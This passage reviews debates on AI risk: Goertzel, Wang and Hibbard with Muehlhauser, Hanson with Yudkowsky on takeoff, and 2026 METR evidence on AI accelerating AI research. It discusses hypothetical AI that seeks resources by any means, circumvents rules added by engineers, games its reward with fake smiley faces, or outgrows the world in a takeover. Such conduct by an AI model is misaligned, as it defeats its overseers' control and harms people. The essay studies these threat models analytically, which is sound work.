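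Goertzel replied that the machine might be impossible in practice. He argued that working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real mind would rely partly on processes that no stated goal controls. As these interacted with the world, the mind's goals might drift, and he suspected they would move away from Mickey Mouse. He suggested that a goal is stupid if an intelligent system that was free to revise its top-level goals through experience would be very unlikely to end up with it. But Muehlhauser had questioned whether a system would use that freedom. And a machine whose goals drifted away from Mickey Mouse might still adopt one equally useless to people. Goertzel said that he had no rigorous argument for his view, and that the institute had none for the opposite view.

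In April, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) turned to Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". It began with the paper's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Goertzel granted that the thesis might be true, but asked why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He instead proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in the actual world, a system's intelligence will strongly affect which final goals it is likely to have.

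The two theses are compatible. Write I for a level of intelligence and G for a final goal. According to Bostrom, an agent can exist for almost any pair (I, G). Goertzel's claim is that

P(G | I),

the probability that an agent of intelligence I has goal G, changes as I changes. Nearly every combination could be possible while some are extremely rare. To make AGI look safer, though, Goertzel needed the probability of goals that are good for people to rise with intelligence, and his thesis does not say which way it moves.

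Later defenders of orthogonality also argued mostly about possibility. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a stronger form, in which pursuing a strange goal is no harder for a mind than working out how to achieve it. In its example, if an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, they would have no special trouble planning a paperclip industry. The example is a good answer to the feeling that a brilliant mind could not apply itself to something so silly, but it doesn't show how often builders will produce a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake.

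Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel argued that calculating pi was too simple a task to need a superintelligence, so the machine would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal. A Less Wrong reader pointed out that people already spend their lives on pi, finding new algorithms and building supercomputers to run them.

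By 2026 Goertzel was calling the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", though he still thought it was probably true in principle. He offered new evidence in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training can change how language models behave, which suggests that machines can learn values. The animal comparison is weak evidence, because mammals also evolved to care for their young, which an AGI need not have done. The language models support his hope that builders can shape a machine's values. But if training can give a model different values, intelligence does not determine them, which fits the orthogonality thesis fairly well.

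Goertzel conceded more in the debate with Shapira. He said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He had also tried to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind, but had failed. In 2012 he had expected a superintelligence to drift away from a bad goal. By 2026 his stronger argument was that good goals would last, which makes it more important to get the first AGI right.

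### Goals that help with almost anything

Bostrom's other thesis was that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or protecting their present goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Goertzel agreed that such aims would be useful for many goals but rejected the inference that agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. He thought it assumed something like natural selection, in which AIs that grab resources outlast those that do not. He argued that careful engineers might build an AI that does not grab resources.

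Muehlhauser answered that the argument depends on planning, not competition. An intelligent system, he said, looks for steps that will achieve its goal, and if more resources would help, it will find that out. Engineers could add rules against it, but a superhuman machine would see the rules as obstacles and look for a way around them. He gave the example of a machine whose only goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. The machine would be very good at solving it, "by whatever means necessary".

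Goertzel then returned to Bostrom's wording, pointing out that a "wide range" of goals does not mean nearly all feasible goals, so the AGIs people actually build may fall outside it. He also objected to describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser, comparing this description to a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power". Muehlhauser decided that they had reached diminishing returns and referred readers to Bostrom's paper.

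Goertzel was right that an aim that helps with most conceivable goals might not help with the few that builders choose. But he did not name a plausible goal for an ambitious AGI that more resources would not help it achieve. Muehlhauser's account of planning explains why such goals may be hard to find. It gives less support to the claim that an AGI would hurt people, because one that also cared about them would have a reason not to take what they need.

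Goertzel ended the dialogue by conceding that his own view, like the institute's, rested on intuition. He wrote that "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". As he saw it, the institute's people felt sure that AGI would kill everyone but could argue only that it plausibly might. He felt sure that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it well, but he too could argue only that this was plausible. He thought the difference was political, because in a democracy people can start a project on a rough intuition but need an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to stop someone else's. That is a fair description of how societies work, but it does not make the project any safer, and people who fear extinction have reason to find it alarming.

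### Pei Wang

Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, talked with Muehlhauser in April 2012. Using his own definition of AGI, he accepted that it was likely this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence and that making it go well would take careful effort. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, he concluded from this definition that nobody can build a guaranteed safe AGI, because its experience will give it new goals that may conflict with its original ones. Even with good goals, it may do harm through ignorance in a new situation. He thought designing a "safe AI" made no more sense than requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. He expected safety to come mainly from education instead, and people to learn how to educate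 AGIs by working with baby ones.

Wang was therefore against Muehlhauser's proposal to slow down work on AI's capabilities and speed up work on safety. He thought nobody had the evidence to ask this of other researchers. Muehlhauser asked whether more research is always safer, and gave the example of making a bird flu virus deadlier to humans. He agreed that a machine's instrumental goals would change with experience, but expected it to protect its final goals. He also said that some safety work, such as finding out what people want, could begin without an AGI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) had just argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. Wang was not persuaded, because in the kind of system he had in mind, the original goals need not keep controlling behavior. If he was right, the institute's plan for a stable goal system would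 fail. But a Less Wrong reader noted that if nobody can make a mind safe in advance, that is also a good reason to build it slowly.

### Bill Hibbard

Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had quarrelled with Yudkowsky years earlier. In 2001 he had proposed training a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding it for that happiness. Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure in a draft chapter, because a superintelligence might obtain that reward by making tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

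Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell them apart but might still count both as happiness. Suppose its trainers show it three human smiles as good examples, and some dogs, cats and boats as bad ones. Both "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these examples, and the trainers will not discover which rule the machine has learned until it meets a smiley face. Hibbard answered that the machine could learn to classify things as people generally do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he no longer wanted to fix in advance how the machine recognized happiness, and wanted it to keep learning. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur one level up, with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of human agreement. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because he was asking what the machine would be rewarded for and Hibbard kept defending what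 it would be able to learn.

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), which took place between April and July, returned to the same disagreement. Hibbard wanted more safety research and agreed that AI would be a disaster if it came before people had solved its technical and political problems. But he thought that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values. He pointed out that programs that learned language statistically from examples did better than programs using rules written by linguists. Today's language models support his point about language. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", so a superintelligence could understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. He compared getting the first superintelligence to care about human values to making the first atomic bomb explode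 in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard then argued that nearly everyone regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so a machine using any reasonable combination of people's values would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that most people think there are fates worse than death, that many would prefer extinction to the status quo if it came without much suffering, and that nobody has a precise definition of "human" to give a machine. Hibbard softened his claim slightly but kept its substance. His point is reasonable for a machine that already acts on a fair model of human values, but the hard part is building such a machine. Muehlhauser added that a machine could also keep everyone alive in a zoo, or lobotomised.

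Hibbard's greatest worry was that an AI would learn its owners' values correctly and help a rich and powerful few dominate everyone else. He wanted a political movement to make sure that AI benefited everyone. He thought it was impossible to slow AI down, because businesses, armies and politicians all had strong reasons to want it. Muehlhauser thought slowing AI down was very difficult but possible, perhaps by changing the minds of a few leading researchers. He shared Hibbard's worry about owners, but was just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously enough. Hibbard attributed their remaining disagreement to different intuitions and said that he had no proof of a technical solution.

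## Robin Hanson's objections after the 2008 debate

Hanson, who had debated takeoff speed with Yudkowsky in 2008, shared Goertzel's doubts about the institute for his own reasons. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he was sceptical of a very local hard takeoff, in which one unnoticed machine in a basement takes over the world within a month. Even if that happened, he saw only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would let its creators constrain the machine much. He thought it even less likely that the design would come from a small team that, like the institute, kept its work secret for fear of helping reckless rivals.

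These doubts multiply. Suppose, with invented odds, that a local takeoff has a 5% chance of happening, that a provable design has a 10% chance of constraining it, and that a small secretive team has a 20% chance of being the one to supply that design. The chance that the team saves the world is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. That is a reason not to expect much from the institute, but it is no comfort about takeoffs. Only the first doubt makes the world safer. The other two mean that a local takeoff, if it came, would probably go ahead unconstrained.

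Hanson himself thought it pretty likely that world economic growth would speed up greatly and suddenly, and that most future intelligence would run on machines. He considered it inevitable that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behavior we would dislike. In this sense he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". But he saw little point in trying to coordinate against it anytime soon, because the risks of attempting a world government seemed worse to him. People's values already differ from their ancestors', and Hanson, like Goertzel, could accept further change of this kind. He was therefore conceding less to the institute than the phrase suggests, since his "unfriendly" covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

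### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson argued against it.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and wrote that the result probably said little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Another reason for caution is that the total fell from 85 votes to 65, with Hanson losing 7 and Yudkowsky 13.

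Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the debate's motion implies. Hanson expected machines to eventually take over much of the world's thinking, and he told the audience there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right. He said somebody should work on that possibility and that Yudkowsky seemed like a good candidate. He objected only to people who treated it as the most likely outcome. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book includes the transcript.

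### What a local takeoff would need

Hanson starts by granting the assumptions of Yudkowsky's scenario. In that scenario, many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking in general remain undiscovered, and humans can't use them because that would require restructuring their brains. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds more insights faster than all the other teams combined, restructures itself to use them, and repeats the process until it is extremely good at thinking. Within weeks its knowledge exceeds everyone else's put together, however little it had at the start. The ordinary advantages of software, such as running on fast chips and being easy to modify, don't help explain its lead, because every competing team has them too.

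Outpacing all rivals put together is harder than outpacing any one of them. If 100 teams each find one useful insight a month and share them all, every team gains 100 a month. An AI that works alone and finds 20 a month is twenty times as good as any single rival, but it still falls further behind every month. It would have to find more than 100 a month to pull ahead.

This assumes that the AI cannot use what the others share. If the others publish everything and the AI's owners publish nothing, the AI gains 120 insights a month to their 100. Yudkowsky joked that the institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else released theirs. Hanson answered that companies usually accept leaking some of their secrets in exchange for learning some of their competitors'. A firm that moves to Silicon Valley knows its employees will carry secrets to their next employer,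 but it also learns from the people it hires. Yudkowsky thought AI projects were different because they mostly rewrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, much as separate species do not exchange genes.

A reader of Hanson's summary raised a different problem. This reader thought the first machine to surpass the best human AI researcher might produce insights at 10 or 100 times that person's rate. If each of the 100 teams works at the rate of one such person, a machine with a hundredfold advantage would match all of them combined, without any single dramatic insight. Hanson could reply that the rivals would soon have such machines too. That reply depends heavily on how soon they would have them, which his general argument does not settle.

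Hanson had several reasons to think powerful architectural insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that broadly useful innovations tend to need many small ones to support them. Older AI researchers usually regarded new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko was the AI system Yudkowsky most respected for its architecture. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. Hanson admitted that Lenat's later system, CYC, contained a great deal of knowledge and still did not learn fast, but he suggested that it might have too little knowledge or the wrong sort.

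In the debate, Hanson compared a mind to New York. Anyone can find fault with the city's roads and pipes, but a better-designed city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's power comes from all the people there doing particular things. He thought a mind likewise depends mostly on its content.

Yudkowsky replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because evolution is slow and had to fit the design into about 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90% of which he took to be junk. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, and certainly not a thousand. The amount of DNA limits how elaborate a newborn's brain can be, but an adult scientist also has decades of learning from other people, which Hanson thought a machine in a basement would lack.

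### Chimpanzees, biases and IQ

Yudkowsky's best evidence for the power of architecture was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas, some larger in humans, yet humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. Hanson attributed this to culture. He argued that language let people pass on what they learned more precisely, and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it. Once humans had crossed that threshold, chimpanzees could not copy them or usefully work with them. He added that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made that ability grow faster.

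Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, nobody can raise a chimp to be a scientist. Hanson said that most animals can't be domesticated, and that a chimp with the right social instincts could do many jobs, even in a laboratory. This does not explain why a tame chimp could not make discoveries. Some difference between human and chimp brains must matter a great deal, but it might be a modest improvement in language and social learning. That would be poor evidence that one AI project could leap past a world of people and machines that already share what they know.

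Human reasoning also has many well-documented flaws, and Yudkowsky called the brain "a completely crap design". Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it was unclear how much biases hurt people in typical real choices. He expected future minds to be more reliable because computing would be cheaper, which would help every team. The flaws suggest that a much better mind is possible, but they are weaker evidence that one team could get most of the improvement at once.

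The argument from IQ is less convincing. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that something general about thinking could be improved. Hanson offered other explanations, such as clever people having children together, or some overall feature of brain chemistry. He saw little reason to think that clever people have an architecture that others lack. Yudkowsky had effectively agreed in the debate when he said that nobody has a complex machine in their brain that other people don't, except in cases of brain damage or genetic defects.

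Hanson did admit that whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer, could come closer to Yudkowsky's fears. Even an almost correct model is useless, but once the model is correct it works as well as a person. If computing was already cheap when a team first got the model right, that team could run many copies before anyone else. Hanson thought this timing relatively unlikely. The exception fits his theory because an emulation gets its content all at once instead of having to rediscover it.

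Hanson gave fifteen reasons against a local intelligence explosion in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser quoted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). Hanson compared the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain in a hidden lair. A reader complained that the sources Hanson cited were not nearly as strong as his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

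### Conflict between generations

Hanson made a different objection in his comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon that Goertzel had found beside the point. The comment was published in an anthology and is reproduced in full in a later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry had little to do with machines. In his account, humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and values have changed faster when power grew faster. People therefore see more change within a lifetime, and older generations increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. He illustrated this by replacing the machines with "descendants" in a passage where Muehlhauser and Salamon described the danger from AI.

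Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more. They hoped the world would slow down until someone could build an AI with a stable and desirable goal written into a transparent design. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power controls social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change. "Value totalitarians", as he called them, would do the same to prevent unwanted changes in values, and would sacrifice growth until they were sure of control. The plan also required that transparent AI be among the first efficient kinds, and that either every team agree to use good values or the first successful team do so and then stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the power it would concentrate, but he granted that it deserved a place among the possible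 responses.

The person who posted the comment replied that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "descendant", but nobody would treat it like a child, so Hanson needed to show that an AGI would resemble a descendant in the ways that matter. Builders who refuse to choose a machine's values still determine them if they use a method that would produce an unfriendly AGI when another would produce a friendly one. A commenter added that generations of humans have differed over gods and over whom they may kill, but not over whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

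This answers the charge of brainwashing well. Children start with human brains and most of the human values that Yudkowsky's essay on fragility was about, so a parent can safely let them disagree, but an AGI may start with neither. However, the reply doesn't address Hanson's worry about power. A team able to stop every other team would be dangerous even if it meant well, and Hibbard had raised a similar fear about AI's owners.

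### Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

The institute's fullest answer to Hanson was a long technical report by Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky asked what returns a mind gets when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking, for example by improving its algorithms or getting more computing power. He illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. By analogy, let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. One initial unit then leads in total to

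1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, progress fizzles out and this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and how fast it grows depends on k and on how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because some of them came out late. If they had all come out at once with the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

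Yudkowsky described a world for each case. Below 1, even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would not be worth its cost, because the easy discoveries are gone. Slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy, and each machine contributes only a tiny part of the progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Well above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and soon surpasses everyone.

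His main evidence for the last case came from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each substantial gain in thinking. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. In a footnote he called the point about evolution "incredibly oversimplified" and promised a better analysis later in the report.

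The evidence is suggestive about speed, but an improvement may be much harder or easier for engineers than for evolution, which tries random mutations, and Hanson would credit much of the human gain to culture. The evidence also leaves locality open. If k were above 1 for the world's AI projects together but below 1 for each one alone, there would be an explosion that no single project could produce by itself. Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its growth curves, so that history could rule some of them out.

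### Evidence from late 2026

Hanson has kept the outline of his view. In a later restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He also argued that technology rarely advances in very large jumps, rarely improves abilities broadly, and, when powerful, rarely stays secret within a single project for long, so a combination of all three is rarer still.

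Hanson's AI timelines have held up badly. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. On its original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year. The new version adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

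The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Work inside the companies looks less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the companies' own figures, requiring success 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed internally, and 41 times as long as those Google's did. This gap matters for takeoff because an AI that improves itself has to do messy research as well as pass tests.

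Still, AI has begun to speed up AI research in at least one company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the main benchmark, the rate was 1.9 times the old one, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Both explanations concern measurement, so the difference may not mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

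Even the tempting reading is far from Yudkowsky's basement. Suppose that Anthropic really does move at 1.9 times the old pace and its rivals at 1.4. Its lead then grows by

1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5

years of old-style progress each year. That could be worth a fortune, but it is not a machine outgrowing the world in weeks.

Google DeepMind may be speeding up too. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs by itself. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and in Naam's comparison, Google's own figures show its models managing much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. But if AI is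 speeding up research at both companies, neither is alone in having that advantage, as Hanson would expect.

The way companies build these models also partly supports Hanson's view. In 2011 Yudkowsky said he did not think building AI was a matter of throwing "warm computers at the problem". Today's language models use enormous amounts of computing power and learn from a vast store of human writing, which is close to what Hanson meant by hardware and content. Architecture mattered too, since nearly all of these models descend from the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. It was the sort of insight Yudkowsky expected, though it spread to competitors, as Hanson had predicted. But Hanson had also told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence was having many tools that were not fully general, which does not fit well with a single language model that can write software, prove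 theorems and hold a conversation.

METR's estimate persuaded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecast moved this far because of one report, so it may move again, especially since METR thought the overall speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

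Early automation of AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. Better models clearly supply more research labour, and progress has already roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the strictest versions of the view that hardware is the bottleneck. A shortage could still limit progress later, when there are far more artificial researchers than chips to run their experiments.

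If it does not, an ordinary lead could become a decisive one. A company that automated its research six months before anyone else, and so worked ten times as fast, would complete five years' worth of research at the old pace before its first rival automated too. This is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than anything Hanson thought likely, though it requires no single sudden insight and starts with a large company that has a lot of hardware.

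Hanson would reply that secrets leak, though AI companies are trying to prevent it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and his colleagues think that if a company trains an AI able to replace its researchers in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. They consider such theft a further danger, although it would also make it harder for one project to outgrow the rest of the world.
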